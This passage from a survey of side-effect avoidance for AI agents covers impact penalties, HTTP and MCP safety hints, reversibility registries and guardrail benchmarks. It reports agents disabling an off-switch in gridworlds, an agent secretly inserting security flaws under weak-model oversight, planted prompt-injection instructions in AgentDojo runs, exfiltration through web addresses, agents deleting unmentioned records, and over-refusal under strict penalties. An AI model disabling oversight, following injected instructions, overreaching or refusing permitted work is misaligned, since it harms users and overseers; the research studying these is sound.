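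The comparison penalizes the agent for starting the trial but gives it no reason to cancel once it has the report. Krakovna and colleagues' 2020 paper describes the same problem with an agent that must open a door to go to the shop. If the agent leaves the door open, the wind knocks over a vase. The stepwise baseline penalizes the agent for the vase when it opens the door, whether or not it closes the door afterwards, so the agent leaves it open.

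An inaction baseline would make the agent close the door and cancel the trial, but also cancel the coat order. The user asked for the coat, while the trial was only a means to the report. No baseline contains this information, so Krakovna and colleagues suggest putting it in the task reward, by rewarding the agent for as long as the wanted result lasts instead of once for achieving it. If the 50 points depend on the coat still being on order at the end, cancelling it no longer raises the agent's score.

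Doing nothing can be a poor baseline. Krakovna and colleagues give the example of a car on a winding road, where doing nothing leads to a crash, so spilling coffee in the car adds no penalty. Similarly, suppose a site will erase the user's photos at midnight unless someone renews the account. If an agent deletes them at noon, a penalty measured against inaction applies only until midnight, because the photos would have been gone after that anyway.

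### Results in gridworlds and SafeLife, 2018 to 2020

Turner and colleagues tested these choices in five gridworlds. The agent had to avoid pushing a crate into a corner, bumping into a person, disabling its off-switch, putting a rescued vase back on the belt, and stopping a pallet on its way to a person.

| Agent | Crate | Person | Off-switch | Vase | Pallet |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No penalty | Failed | Failed | Failed | Passed | Passed |
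| Relative reachability, inaction baseline | Passed | Passed | Failed | Failed | Passed |
| Attainable utility, stepwise baseline | Passed | Passed | Passed | Passed | Passed |
| The same, starting-state baseline | Passed | Passed | Failed | Passed | Failed |
| The same, inaction baseline | Passed | Passed | Passed | Failed | Passed |
| The same, counting only losses | Passed | Passed | Failed | Passed | Passed |

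Most of the difference comes from the choice of baseline and from counting gains as well as losses. Turner and colleagues themselves expect that relative reachability would pass all five tests if it used the same baseline and counted gains too. The agent that passed all five had a perfect model of its world and planned nine steps ahead. A version that learned without a model failed the off-switch test.

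The 2020 future-tasks experiments examined tasks that require an irreversible step. In one, the agent collected coins, which then disappeared, while boxes stood in its way. Rewarding the agent for being able to return to the starting state made no difference, because taking the first coin made that impossible. It still pushed every box against a wall, causing two side effects with two boxes and three with three. With the future-tasks bonus, it caused none in the two-box version. The exact calculation of the bonus ran out of memory on the three-box version, where a neural network approximation averaged 1.04 side effects.

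SafeLife, a game built on Conway's Game of Life, was a much harder test. Cells on a grid live or die depending on their neighbours, so one disturbance can spread unpredictably. The agent earns points for creating or removing certain cells, and the side effects are damage to green patterns that the reward ignores. *SafeLife 1.0* (2019), which introduced the game, concluded that the existing penalties needed further research before anyone could use them in large, changing worlds.

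*Avoiding Side Effects in Complex Environments* (Turner, Ratzlaff and Tadepalli, 2020) did so within a year. It used a single auxiliary goal, which a neural network derived from 100,000 steps of random exploration. The next table compares its agent with one that had no penalty.

| Task | Side effects, as a share of those without a penalty | Task reward |
|---|---|---|
| Create cells, few green patterns | 28% | Higher |
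| Remove cells | About 75% | About the same |
| Create cells, more green patterns | 63% | Lower |
| Create cells while new ones appear at random | 39% | 11% higher |

The penalty could reduce damage without reducing reward, which SafeLife's creators had doubted. But the agents were tested on the same boards they had trained on, and a large enough penalty made them stop moving. A cruder penalty on any cell that differed from its starting value led to fewer side effects in the second and third tasks, but also less reward. The fourth task is more like a busy website because its world kept changing by itself, and there the cruder penalty usually left agents with no reward.

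### Matching the formulas to the classification

Several terms that earlier sections defined in words have a close formal counterpart.

| Term | Formal counterpart | Where the match fails |
|---|---|---|
| Exact restoration | The agent can reach the earlier state again, with γ = 1 | Only if the state includes what other people know |
| Effort of undoing | The number of steps, through γ^N | A one-click cancellation with a $40 fee counts as one step |
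| Compensation | A different state that serves the auxiliary goals almost as well | Random goals may not include the user's |
| Undo window | The future in which the agent does nothing | The agent must know the deadline |
| Residue | States still out of reach after the undo | Harmless and harmful traces count alike |
| Effects on third parties | Other people's prospects, V | Someone has to estimate V |

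Attainable utility generalises relative reachability, and compensated actions such as refunds show why this is useful. A refunded purchase leaves two extra lines on the bank statement, so the user can never return to the exact earlier state. Relative reachability would count this as a permanent loss. Attainable utility would count almost no loss, because the user can still do almost everything with the money that they could before.

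The formulas also help explain why it is so hard to agree on a single ranking of web actions. Ranking posting a review against emptying the recycle bin would require a caring coefficient that sets how many points of the user's loss equal one point of someone else's. The formula doesn't provide that number, and even a high coefficient doesn't replace the other person's consent.

### What doesn't carry over to the web

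The calculations for the mailbox were easy because it had four states and every move was known. A web agent can't see the server's records or what happens in a restaurant's kitchen. *AI Agents Should be Regulated Based on the Extent of Their Autonomous Operations* (2025) gives this as the main obstacle to using impact measures on advanced agents, which work in open-ended settings that nobody can observe completely. If a cancelled booking leaves a mark on the user's record that no page shows, the penalty won't include it.

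The web also has no list of states. Exact relative reachability compares every pair of states, which Krakovna and colleagues say is impractical beyond gridworlds. Attainable utility needs only a few learned goals, and other researchers have trained models to estimate reversibility directly. But learning requires practice, and the SafeLife agents began with random exploration, which on a live shopping site would mean placing random orders. Turner and colleagues note that their penalty doesn't prevent harmful mistakes during training.

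The same problem affects the choice of β or λ. In the 2020 experiments, Krakovna and colleagues tried several values of β and kept the highest one that still let the agent finish its task. A developer could do this on a copy of a website, but a copy has no real recipients or sellers, so it would be a poor guide to effects on them.

Other people's interests are even harder to estimate. When an agent cancels a dinner reservation, the restaurant may be annoyed or relieved, depending on whether it has a waiting list. An agent could use rough assumptions, such as that nobody likes losing access to a file, but these come from general knowledge about people, not from the formula.

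The research applies partly to tasks whose purpose is an irreversible change, such as closing an account, sending a resignation letter or filing a tax return. A plain reversibility test is useless once the task requires a permanent step, as the coin experiment showed. Relative reachability still distinguishes closing the account from closing it and also destroying a shared album. But it still penalizes closing the account, and if β is too high the agent will refuse to do what the user clearly asked for. A person can settle the matter by saying "yes, close it", but the formulas can represent this confirmation only through the size of the task reward.

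### Penalties on language-model agents

Published attempts to apply these penalties to language-model agents appear to be rare. *Small agents should know what their tools do* (2026) observes that research on the side effects of these agents' tools has mostly tested finished agents and seldom changed how they are trained. In *POLAR*, Kang, Cho and colleagues (2026) score the reversibility of an agent's proposed actions, but with hand-written rules.

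*Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* (Overman and Bayati, 2026) is the clearest exception. It names three limits of attainable utility preservation: the method requires the best achievable value for every auxiliary goal, offers no principled way to set λ, and doesn't guarantee how often harm will occur. The paper replaces the auxiliary goals with scores from "overseers", which can be smaller language models. An action's penalty is the sum, over all overseers, of the absolute difference between each overseer's scores for that action and for a cautious default.

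After each step, the system adds η × (loss − α) to the weight λ, where α is the rate of harm the operator will accept. With η = 0.1 and α = 0.10, one violation raises λ by 0.09 and each clean step lowers it by 0.01. The weight therefore stays level if there is one violation in ten steps, and rises if there are more.

Overman and Bayati tested this on MACHIAVELLI, a set of text adventure games with labels for ethical violations such as deception and theft. Claude Sonnet 4.5 chose the actions, and five overseers based on the weaker Claude Haiku 4.5 each scored one concern, such as honesty or fairness. These are the results for one game, over ten runs of 100 steps:

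| Setting | Violation rate | Average reward |
|---|---|---|
| Always the cautious default | 0% | 35.0 |
| Target of 5% | 6.2% | 39.5 |
| Target of 10% | 10.9% | 49.0 |
| Target of 15% | 12.7% | 55.5 |
| No penalty | 21.5% | 54.0 |

At the loosest target, the agent committed about 40% fewer violations with no loss of reward. The stricter targets reduced the reward somewhat, and the agent slightly missed the strictest one. The method also worked in a second test, in which weaker models reviewed the code of a stronger agent that sometimes had secret instructions to insert security flaws.

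This avoids the need for a list of states, since an overseer needs only a description of the proposed action. But it also changes what the penalty means. In the mailbox, 0.70 was calculated from which moves were possible, whereas an overseer's score is a model's estimate and can be wrong about whether a site keeps deleted files. The games had no "do nothing" option, so Overman and Bayati used the action with the fewest violations as the default. On a website, stopping to ask the user would be a natural default.

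The guarantee also depends on learning about harm reasonably soon. Overman and Bayati show that a limited delay only slows the adjustment, but Anthropic took 72 days to find its model's false tip to the Philadelphia police, and an agent could take thousands more actions in that time. Overman and Bayati also say that the method is better suited to limiting the long-run rate of violations than to preventing very rare catastrophes. An agent could stay within a target of one violation per hundred steps even if one of those violations sent a client's medical records to a mailing list.

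## Classifying by labels written in advance

Someone who knows a site or tool can label the effects of its actions in advance, and the harness can look up the label before the agent acts. The agent then doesn't have to work out the effects itself, as it does with an impact penalty. The web has had labels of this kind since the 1990s.

### Safe and idempotent requests

A browser contacts a site by sending requests in HTTP, the protocol that carries web pages, and every request names a method. GET fetches a page, POST submits data and DELETE removes something. The current standard, *HTTP Semantics* (Fielding, Nottingham and Reschke, 2022), defines two properties of methods:

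- A method is safe if it is essentially read-only, so the browser neither asks for nor expects a change on the server. GET is safe.
- A method is idempotent if sending the same request several times should have the same effect on the server as sending it once. All safe methods are idempotent, and so is DELETE.

After a timeout, an agent can therefore send a DELETE request again, whereas a second POST might place a second order.

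Some sites use request methods that the HTTP standard defines as safe, such as GET, for actions that change data, and others use unsafe methods for actions that only read it. For example, some newsletters contain a link that unsubscribes readers as soon as they open it. Opening the link sends a GET request, so an agent that opened every link to summarise the newsletter would also cancel the subscription. The standard requires site owners to block unsafe actions on GET requests, but nothing forces them to comply.

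Many sites send searches by POST because long search criteria don't fit well in a web address, so an agent that paused at every POST would ask permission even to search for flights. IETF's *The HTTP QUERY Method* (2025) proposes a separate method for such searches, which carries the criteria in the body of the request, as POST does, but is defined as safe and idempotent. http.dev's *HTTP Methods* now lists QUERY as a published specification, RFC 10008, but it helps only on sites that switch to it.

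The HTTP method is a coarse label even on a site that follows the rules. An ordinary web form can send only GET or POST, so saving a draft, ordering a book and reporting a stranger's post may all use POST. The harness can read a form's method in its code before the agent submits it. If a button runs a script instead, the harness can detect the method only when the browser is about to send the request.

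### The Model Context Protocol's four hints

Many agents use outside services through the Model Context Protocol (MCP). An MCP server offers named tools, such as "delete_file", and the host, the application running the model, passes the model's calls to them. Since March 2025, a server has been able to attach four yes-or-no hints to each tool. The project's blog, Model Context Protocol (2026), gives the hints' defaults and examples of their use.

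| Hint | Question it answers | Default | What a host might do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Read-only | Does the tool leave its environment unchanged? | No | Skip the confirmation if yes |
| Destructive | Can it destroy something, as opposed to only adding? | Yes | Show a warning if yes |
| Idempotent | Is it safe to repeat the same call? | No | Retry after a failure if yes |
| Open-world | Does it deal with outside entities? | Yes | Distrust what comes back if yes |

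A tool without hints therefore counts as the worst case on all four. The protocol requires hosts to treat hints as untrusted unless they come from a trusted server, since a server can label a tool read-only even if it deletes files. When the hints were first proposed, Justin Spahr-Summers, one of the protocol's creators, wondered "how a client makes use of this flag knowing that it's not trustable".

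A host can act on a warning, such as a "destructive" hint, from any server, but it should accept a reassurance, such as a "read-only" hint, only from a server it trusts. A false warning leads to an unnecessary question for the user, while a false reassurance may cause the user to lose files.

Even when developers set the hints accurately, the hints leave out most of what determines whether an action can be undone. An email adds a message and destroys nothing, so a developer could fairly mark an email tool as non-destructive. The open-world hint would be "yes" both for that tool and for one that only searches the web. *When Tool Calls Succeed but Workflows Fail* (Trofimov and Novikov, 2026) lists eight capabilities that a tool would need to offer to prevent common failures, such as a way to find out whether a timed-out call worked. The hints don't fully express any of them. Even the idempotent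 hint doesn't provide an order number or similar key that would let a server recognise a repeated request.

In July 2026 Trofimov and Novikov also collected the hints on 98,291 tools from 4,838 servers in the official MCP registry. Of these tools, 74.0% had at least one hint, but a single publisher supplied 45% of the tools and filled in every hint on all of them. Among other publishers' tools, 47.2% had no hints. The destructive hint is meaningful only for tools that aren't read-only, and just 12.9% of all tools had a usable one. The researchers didn't call any tools, so the census doesn't show how many hints were accurate.

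Most hosts ignore the destructive hint. In *When Neither Side Confirms*, Yao, Yang and colleagues (2026) traced the code of 41 open-source applications and developer kits. In 39 of them, the hint changed nothing because the host either asked for approval before the call regardless of the hint or didn't ask at all. The researchers also paired 269 destructive tools with the 25 applications in the group, and in 60.7% of the pairs, the default settings didn't require a person's approval.

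If every application asked the user unless a tool's hints marked it as read-only or non-destructive, that share would fall to 5.4%. The remaining cases would be destructive tools whose hints marked them as safe. The drawback is that users would get more questions about tools that had looked destructive but turned out not to be, with the share of pairs in which the user gets a question rising from 32.5% to 82.6%.

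### Web verbs

The web verbs that Jiang and colleagues want sites to publish in place of clicks could carry more information than four hints. Each verb can have preconditions, which must hold before the call, and postconditions, which must hold after it, as well as policy tags and a log. For example, a verb for cancelling a subscription might require the user's confirmation before the call and an account page that shows no future payment after it. Software could check both conditions.

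Jiang and colleagues built verbs for more than ten websites and tried them on over a hundred tasks, all of which succeeded. One task was to rank hotels in Anchorage by their total distance from a set of museums. The agent with verbs looked up each distance and added them, while a clicking agent measured one route through all the museums, which answered a different question. These results are good evidence that verbs make agents more reliable, but they don't test the safety labels, since the two tasks described in detail only search and compare. The paper leaves open how to write consent and a site's policies as conditions.

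How much each verb does also matters. Jiang and colleagues note that a shop could offer search, add-to-cart and checkout as separate verbs or combine them in one. They prefer separate verbs because an agent can then compare products. Separate verbs are also better for labelling. A combined verb needs the strict label of its payment step, so the agent would have to ask for approval before it had found a product.

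Sites may have little reason to maintain another interface, but Jiang and colleagues argue that outsiders can write verbs by wrapping a site's existing pages in a script, much as people write browser extensions. That would cover more sites sooner, but outsiders can't see the site's server, so they may not know whether "Remove" hides a record or permanently deletes it.

### WebMCP and its adoption

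The closest thing in actual browsers is WebMCP, a proposed web standard that lets a page register tools for agents, such as one for checkout (Google, 2026). The Web Machine Learning Community Group's early draft of *WebMCP* had only one behavioural label, a read-only hint. Google's guidance for site owners (2026), updated in September, adds a "consequential" hint for "high-stakes or non-reversible actions" such as booking travel or transferring money.

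The consequential hint is useful for deciding when to ask, but it merges severity with reversibility, so an agent can't tell from it whether a booking has free cancellation. For tools without clear labels, Google (2026) advises agent developers to assume that the tool changes something. MCP has the same cautious default.

Few people can use any of this yet. According to Chromestatus's *Intent to Experiment* (2026), Google planned to test WebMCP in Chrome versions 149 to 156 and release it in version 157. The notice recorded no position from the makers of the Firefox and Safari engines. In October 2026, Google's documentation still described WebMCP as a trial. Microsoft's *WebMCP* announces a similar trial in the Edge browser that expires on 17 November. *What Is WebMCP?*, a page in an independent directory, also lists the browser built into ChatGPT's desktop app.

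Sites are further behind than browsers in adopting WebMCP. *WebMCP*, by Lumar, a company that checks websites for agent-readiness, reports that almost no publisher has deployed the technology and that Expedia, Booking.com and Shopify have only announced plans. It cites a July 2026 survey that found almost no use outside demonstrations.

### A registry of 536 tools

Waghmare and Sufi used AI assistance to draft a registry that assigns one of their five reversibility classes to each of 536 tools on 20 MCP servers, without waiting for the tools' developers to label them. Each server's record links to evidence about its tools, and every label comes with a reason.

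The basic class covers the broadest effect a tool can have. A set of 58 rules, covering 40 tools, can then lower this class based on a call's arguments, as when a file-editing tool only previews a change. A rule must match a specific harmless form, and the absence of alarming words isn't enough. For example, a database command that begins with SELECT normally just reads, but it can call a function that changes data. If an argument is missing or no rule fits, the call keeps the basic class.

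A tool that isn't in the registry gets R4, the strictest class, unless a trusted server's hints place it lower. By default, the software prompts the user for R2, R3 and R4, and leaves R0 and R1 to the host's existing permissions.

Waghmare and Sufi checked 738 combinations of rules and arguments, and the software gave the expected class every time. But they derived the expected classes from the same rules, so the test shows that the software follows the rules, not that the rules are right.

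They also compared the registry with the tools' own MCP hints. They classed tools with a read-only hint as R0 and other open-world tools as R4. The remaining tools were classed as R3 if destructive and R1 if not. Separately, Sufi reviewed a sample of the registry's labels. The next table gives both results by class.

| Registry class | Tools | Hints gave the same class | Reviewer gave the same class |
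|---|---|---|---|
| R0, no effect | 333 | 280 of 303 | 28 of 34 |
| R1, restorable | 31 | 7 of 28 | 1 of 31 |
| R2, compensable | 18 | 0 of 13 | 5 of 16 |
| R3, hard to recover | 39 | 3 of 39 | 11 of 33 |
| R4, irreversible | 115 | 73 of 98 | 30 of 34 |
| All | 536 | 363 of 481 | 75 of 148 |

The hints and the registry differed for 118 of the 481 comparable tools, or 24.5%. They agreed on 92% of the tools in R0, but on only 47% of the others. None of the R2 tools matched, because no combination of hints translates into R2. For 61 tools, going by the hints instead of the registry would change whether the agent asks, adding a question for 41 and removing one for 20.

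Both labels are unverified claims about the same tool, so the 24.5% isn't an error rate. Either label could be wrong when they differ, and agreement doesn't mean they are right. In one case, the registry lists a Git commit as R1, but Waghmare and Sufi's own experiments showed that a commit can't be fully undone after a merge.

The review doesn't measure accuracy either. Sufi, a co-author, gave the first nine ratings with explanations, then approved an AI's suggestions for the other 139 in batches. At least one suggestion was wrong, putting a browser search tool in R0 even though the tool has an option to write its results to a file. The registry and the review can therefore disagree because the reviewer made a mistake, or may agree only because the registry and the AI's suggestions share an assumption.

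The sample also lowered the overall match rate, to 51%, because it included every R1 and R2 tool, though these are rare in the registry. If each class counted in proportion to its size, the rate would be about 74%. The reviewer matched 58 of 68 labels in R0 and R4, but only 17 of 80 in R1, R2 and R3. The labels for these three classes, which distinguish kinds of undoing, are therefore the weakest part of the registry.

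### Replaying 2,158 recorded runs

Waghmare and Sufi then estimated how often their labels would interrupt an agent. They used 2,158 recorded runs of Claude 3.7 Sonnet, a model from early 2025, on AgentDojo and τ²-bench, two sets of simulated tasks such as changing a flight or sending a workplace message. In 949 of the runs, the agent encountered planted instructions meant to make it do something harmful, and the other 1,209 were ordinary. An approval point is a recorded call that would have required the user's approval under a given rule.

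The replay also used a "session guard". Once an agent has read any data, the guard raises the label to R4 for every call that could send data out, unless the destination is on an approved list. These calls include opening a web page, because an agent can put private data into the address it requests.

| Rule | Approval points in 1,209 ordinary runs | Harmful actions stopped for approval, out of 29 |
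|---|---|---|
| Ask only about high-severity actions | 1,087 | 9 |
| Ask about everything that writes | 1,895 | 18 |
| Classes with the session guard | 1,904 | 29 |
| The same, but web visits count as ordinary reading | 1,891 | 18 |

The five classes with the session guard produced 1,904 questions, nine more than a plain read/write rule. Both averaged about 1.57 questions per run. Waghmare and Sufi state that the results don't support the hypothesis that their method would reduce the number of questions. In five of the seven task areas, including airlines and retail, the two rules produced the same number of questions, probably because almost every action that changed anything there belonged to R2 or higher, which always triggers a question.

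A finer scale can reduce the number of questions the agent asks only if the agent may handle actions in the milder classes differently. Under the R2 policy, the user can approve a budget in advance, but the replay gave the agent no budget. Saving copies of files first can turn an edit into R1, but doing so removed only one approval point from the ordinary runs.

Catching 11 more harmful actions is a real improvement, but the whole gain comes from treating web visits as a way to leak data. When web visits count as ordinary reading, the result is the same as the read/write rule's. A read/write rule could include the same precaution without any reversibility classes.

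Waghmare and Sufi list several limits. The simulated tools weren't the 536 in the registry, so an analyst had to match 106 of them to classes by hand. Attacks succeeded in 47 runs, but only 29 could be tied to a particular action. Nobody answered the questions, and the count continued after each one, although a refusal might have changed the rest of the run. They conclude that their evidence doesn't establish that the registry's labels are correct overall or that using the registry reduces real harm, and they warn that records can go out of date when a tool changes.

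### Coverage, authorship and content

Despite these gaps, labels have practical advantages over a model's judgement. Looking one up takes almost no time, the same call always gets the same class, and anyone can dispute an entry. Once someone finds the problem with Git merges, the registry's maintainers can correct the label for every user at once.

The main weakness of these labels for web agents is that they cover too few actions. The registry contains 536 tools, while Trofimov and Novikov's census counts 98,291. Both include only tools, but many web agents act by clicking on pages, and a single label for "click" would have to cover every button on the web. Until sites publish their own labels, the HTTP method is often the only label available.

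Labels also depend on who writes them. A shop that profits from forgotten subscriptions has little reason to mark "Start free trial" as consequential. Honest developers can also leave gaps by relying on each other. Yao and colleagues quote the developers of a server for mapping software, who say it skips its own confirmation by default "because MCP clients gate destructive tool calls themselves". But 32 of the 41 hosts examined in the study have no approval step by default.

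*Description-Code Inconsistency in Real-world MCP Servers* (2026) recommends that hosts demote or disable a tool whose behavior doesn't match its description. This is sensible, but it works only after someone notices the mismatch, which may be too late if the tool has already taken an irreversible action.

Finally, a label written in advance can't reflect content that doesn't exist yet. A rule on a tool's arguments can check whether an email's recipient is on an approved list, but an agent can use the same tool to send that recipient either a harmless message or a damaging one.

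## Predicting whether an action can be undone

Suppose a user asks an agent to free up space on a photo site whose buttons nobody has classified in advance. An album called "Summer" has a button marked "Remove" beside it. Clicking it might hide the album from the user's own list, move it to a recycle bin, or delete it for all eleven people who share it. Some part of the system has to predict whether the click can be undone before the harness performs it.

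A guardrail is a separate check that predicts whether an action, such as a click that deletes a photo album, can be undone. It can use a model to classify the click or predict what would happen next. It can also inspect the button and the request it sends, look for steps that would restore the album, or use what an agent has learned from earlier attempts.

### Classifying the page and the click

The simplest guardrail is a classifier. Zheng and colleagues write it as a function:

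f(S, A, R) → y

The model receives a page S, a proposed action A and a written definition R of the risk levels, and assigns a label y, which is SAFE, LOW or HIGH. The page is given either as a screenshot with a box around the button or as an accessibility tree with the button's number. The model is prompted to describe the page, predict the action's likely outcome and then choose a label. If the label reaches a level the user has set, the agent pauses.

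WebGuard, a collection released in July 2025 to test such classifiers, contains 4,939 actions from 193 websites, of which roughly 1,100 are labelled HIGH, 2,300 LOW and 1,560 SAFE. Annotators spent up to an hour on each site, recording every action they could find that changed something. They met any preconditions first, such as filling in a form before labelling its submit button. Anything they left unlabelled on a page counted as SAFE, and three reviewers checked the results.

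The researchers fine-tuned Qwen2.5-VL-7B, a small open model, on 1,982 actions and split the rest into four test sets. Recall here is the share of HIGH actions that the model labelled HIGH.

| Test | What the fine-tuned model had not seen | Actions (sites) | Accuracy before and after | HIGH recall before and after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cross-action | These actions, though it knew the sites | 495 (102) | 39.0% → 86.7% | 20.2% → 83.2% |
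| Cross-website | These sites, though it knew similar ones | 650 (35) | 42.8% → 87.8% | 21.1% → 90.2% |
| Cross-domain | Any social or entertainment site | 1,669 (39) | 38.3% → 75.2% | 22.3% → 66.8% |
| Long-tail | These rarely visited sites | 143 (15) | 26.6% → 84.6% | 14.0% → 86.0% |

Overall, fine-tuning raised accuracy from 37% to 80% and recall on the HIGH class from 20% to 76%. Results were weakest on unfamiliar kinds of sites, which an agent on the open web will often encounter.

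Much larger models without this training did worse. According to the headline finding, GPT-4o, o3, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and others stayed under 60% on both measures, but the detailed results contain exceptions. GPT-4o reached 69.2% accuracy on the cross-domain test when it read the page as text. GPT-4o-mini identified between 56% and 80% of HIGH actions, but in one test where it identified 78%, it recognised only 6.5% of the LOW ones, probably because it labelled most of them HIGH.

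Extra reasoning improved accuracy but did not improve detection of HIGH actions, which matters most. On the cross-domain test with text pages, Claude 3.7 Sonnet caught 40.5% of HIGH actions without extended thinking and 34.4% with it.

Zheng and colleagues consider even 95% recall too low, since the guardrail would miss one risky action in twenty. The errors also add up over a long task. If the errors are independent, the chance of catching all of ten high-risk actions is about 60% with 95% recall and about 6% with 76% recall.

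Models repeatedly raised two kinds of false alarm. They flagged harmless steps in a serious process, such as moving between pages of a US passport application, although nothing takes effect until the applicant clicks "Submit". They also treated a "Checkout" button as the purchase itself, when it often just opens the next page of the order. In both cases the model seems to have judged the subject of the page or the word on the button instead of what the click would change. This can also make a model miss a real risk, because the button that places an order may say only "Continue".

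WebGuard's HIGH label also covers financial and legal risk and effects on others, so 76% recall does not measure how well a model predicts whether the user can undo an action.

### Overrated risks in phone apps

Zhang and colleagues tested how well models predict whether an action can be undone, using recordings of actions in phone apps. They tried GPT-4 with text and with images, Gemini 1.5 Flash, MM1.5 and Ferret-UI, and gave each model several kinds of prompt. Accuracy on reversibility ranged from 46.6% to 67.1%.

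The models also rated each action's overall impact as minimal, moderate or significant. GPT-4 with images scored highest, at 58.37%, when its prompt included the full list of impact categories, worked examples and an instruction to reason step by step. Without these, it scored 25.84%. Annotators had rated 49.3% of the actions moderate, so a program that always answered "moderate" would have got 103 of the 209 recordings right, compared with 122 for the best model.

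Many of the errors were overestimates. For example, GPT-4 rated clearing a calculator's empty history as significant. Zhang and colleagues suggest that models may react to any deletion, or that a prompt full of possible harms leads them to find some. A guardrail like this would stop the agent from removing the "Summer" album, but probably also from removing an empty one.

### Tests of newer models

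All of these models are old, and the tests of newer ones use different labels, so the scores are not directly comparable. In *OSGuard*, Mohammadmirzaei and Flanigan (2026) collected 324 proposed desktop actions and had people label each as allowed, unrelated to the task, or unsafe, meaning that it has a consequential side effect the task doesn't require. The guardrail receives both the user's instruction and the screen, unlike WebGuard's classifiers.

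| Guardrail | Accuracy on all 324 actions | Accuracy on 58 actions from tasks with an added hazard |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro Preview | 79.9% | 50.0% |
| GPT-5.1 | 63.3% | 56.9% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 60.2% | 43.1% |
| DeAction, running on Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 58% | 46.5% |

DeAction, a purpose-built guardrail, scored 84% on its designers' benchmark but detected only 21% of the unsafe actions here. The same model with a plain prompt detected 48%.

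The actions in the last column come from tasks where the obvious shortcut does damage. In one, the user asks the agent to clear the YouTube history, but the browser's history also contains other sites. Deleting everything would complete the task but also destroy records the user never mentioned. Claude Sonnet 4.5 completed 28 of 45 such tasks safely and caused damage in the other 17, most often when it could overwrite or delete something.

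Adding Gemini as a guardrail hardly helped. The agent still completed 28 tasks safely and caused damage in 15, and the guardrail halted two. The guardrail turned one damaging run into a safe one and stopped another, but it also stopped a run that would have succeeded. A guardrail that is right about 80% of single actions can make little difference to whole tasks because its errors cluster around the hazards.

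False alarms seem to be less of a problem for stronger 2026 models, at least when the agent calls named functions. *Shortcut Sensitivity in Agent-Safety Evaluations* (2026) reports how often models blocked safe calls in recorded AgentDojo runs. Of 868 safe calls, Claude Opus 4.8 blocked 12, Claude Sonnet 5 blocked 21, and GPT-5.6 Terra blocked 13. Claude Haiku 4.5 blocked 241, and all but two of these were among the 321 calls that carried a particular marker, so it seems to have relied on a surface feature. A guardrail that never blocked anything would have no false alarms, so these counts don't measure how well the models catch unsafe calls.

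An action's effect is easier to predict from a function's name than from a button, so false alarms could be more common on ordinary web pages. Neither test shows how well the models of late 2026 would do on WebGuard's actions.

### Simulating the outcome

Zheng and colleagues suggest that guardrails need a world model, which predicts the next state from the current one and a proposed action. For websites, this is usually a language model that describes the outcome in words. *SeerGuard* (2026) applies the idea to phone apps. It mentions two earlier web systems, WMA and WebDreamer, that used descriptions of predicted outcomes to choose actions that would help complete the task.

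Chen, Liao and colleagues (2026), in *SafePred*, turn the method into a guardrail:

1. The world model receives the page, the proposed action, the user's task, a list of safety rules, the last few steps and the agent's plan.
2. It describes the immediate change on the screen. Separately, it describes the longer-term effect on the task, including whether the action creates an obstacle that the agent can't recover from.
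3. It lists the rules that this outcome would break, with reasons.
4. A fixed formula turns the list into a risk score r, and the action passes if r is no higher than a threshold τ.
5. If no proposed action passes, the agent gets the explanation, revises its plan and tries again, up to a set number of times.

SafePred predicts an action's longer-term effect in a single step, because errors accumulate when a model predicts one page after another. The paper's example is an agent that upgrades a computer's main copy of Python to get a project running. The upgrade fixes the immediate problem but breaks other software that needs the old version, and repairing the damage may require reinstalling the system.

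For the photo album, a useful prediction would be that "Summer" disappears from the list and ten other people lose their photos. The model can only infer the loss of photos from how similar sites work. If this site only hides the album, that part of the prediction will be wrong, but it will read just as fluently.

The SafePred paper reports safety scores above 97.6% on two benchmarks. *Predictive Safety Guardrails Do Not Always Make LLM Agents Safer* (Zhao, Liu et al., 2026) examined where such gains come from by comparing agents with no predictions, agents that could request predictions, and agents with a compulsory check that could block an action. The next table gives the results for digital workflows, on scales from 0 to 100. The safety score measures whether the agent used only the tools, data and information flows it was allowed.

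| Agent | Safety: none | Safety: on request | Safety: compulsory | Completion: none | Completion: compulsory |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-27B | 76.8 | 73.4 | 85.1 | 83.6 | 82.4 |
| Gemini-3.7-Flash | 69.5 | 70.1 | 72.2 | 88.1 | 88.2 |
| GLM-5.3-Flash | 64.4 | 62.5 | 74.5 | 85.7 | 77.3 |
| GPT-5.6-Terra | 72.5 | 75.1 | 78.3 | 89.8 | 85.2 |

The compulsory check made all four agents safer here, though its effects on simulated household tasks were mixed. It also used about 6.3 times as many tokens, the units of text that a model processes. Letting agents request predictions had little effect, partly because they did so in fewer than half of the tasks.

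The researchers then replaced the real explanation given to Qwen with irrelevant text, which raised its safety score to 88.6 and lowered completion to 71.9. Inverting the predictions gave the highest safety score, 90.1, but completion was only 13.7. An agent that gets almost nothing done breaks few rules, so a high safety score doesn't show that the guardrail predicted anything correctly.

Accurate predictions were not enough either. In another condition, Zhao and colleagues ran each proposed action in a separate copy of the environment and gave the agent the real result. Safety was 84.7 and completion 78.3, slightly below the scores with ordinary predictions, and the agent could still go wrong at a later step. Several world models also missed many more risks when they had to predict beyond the next action. This is a serious weakness for judging reversibility, because a deletion may become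 permanent only weeks later, when someone empties the recycle bin or the site does so automatically.

### Inspecting the button and the request

WebOperator, as Dihan and colleagues describe it, uses simple rules instead of a prediction. It doesn't flag scrolling or switching tabs. It flags a click on a button unless the label suggests something temporary, such as "back", "search" or "refresh". It also flags pressing Enter, since that often submits a form. It would therefore flag a click on "Remove" if the site built it as a button, but not if it were a link.

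After the click, WebOperator checks which requests the browser sent and counts POST, PUT, PATCH and DELETE as signs of a lasting change. This check confirmed only about 37% of the flags raised before the click. The 37% isn't a true accuracy figure, because a harmless search sent by POST counts as confirmed and a GET link that cancels a subscription doesn't. It also leaves out harmful clicks that were never flagged.

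WebOperator inspects the request too late to stop it. A harness could instead hold any request that might change data until the guardrail has inspected it. The request may reveal more about the action than the button does, for instance if it contains the words "delete" and "permanent".

The agent still uses the flags to plan. It tries safe actions first and postpones flagged ones, since a lasting change could make its record of earlier pages useless. To return to an earlier page, it first replays the route in a second tab and compares each page with a saved snapshot. If anything differs, it abandons the attempt and leaves the main tab unchanged.

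With GPT-4o, WebOperator completed 54.6% of the 812 tasks in WebArena, a set of working test websites that includes a shop and a forum. The best earlier agent of the same type, using the same model, had completed 37.2%. A smaller experiment on 155 tasks separated the components:

| Version | Tasks completed |
|---|---|
| Several proposed actions, no search | 54.8% |
| With a plain search that can go back | 51.6% |
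| With detection of lasting changes and quicker routes back | 51.6% |
| With a rule for choosing the next action, which postpones risky ones | 58.7% |
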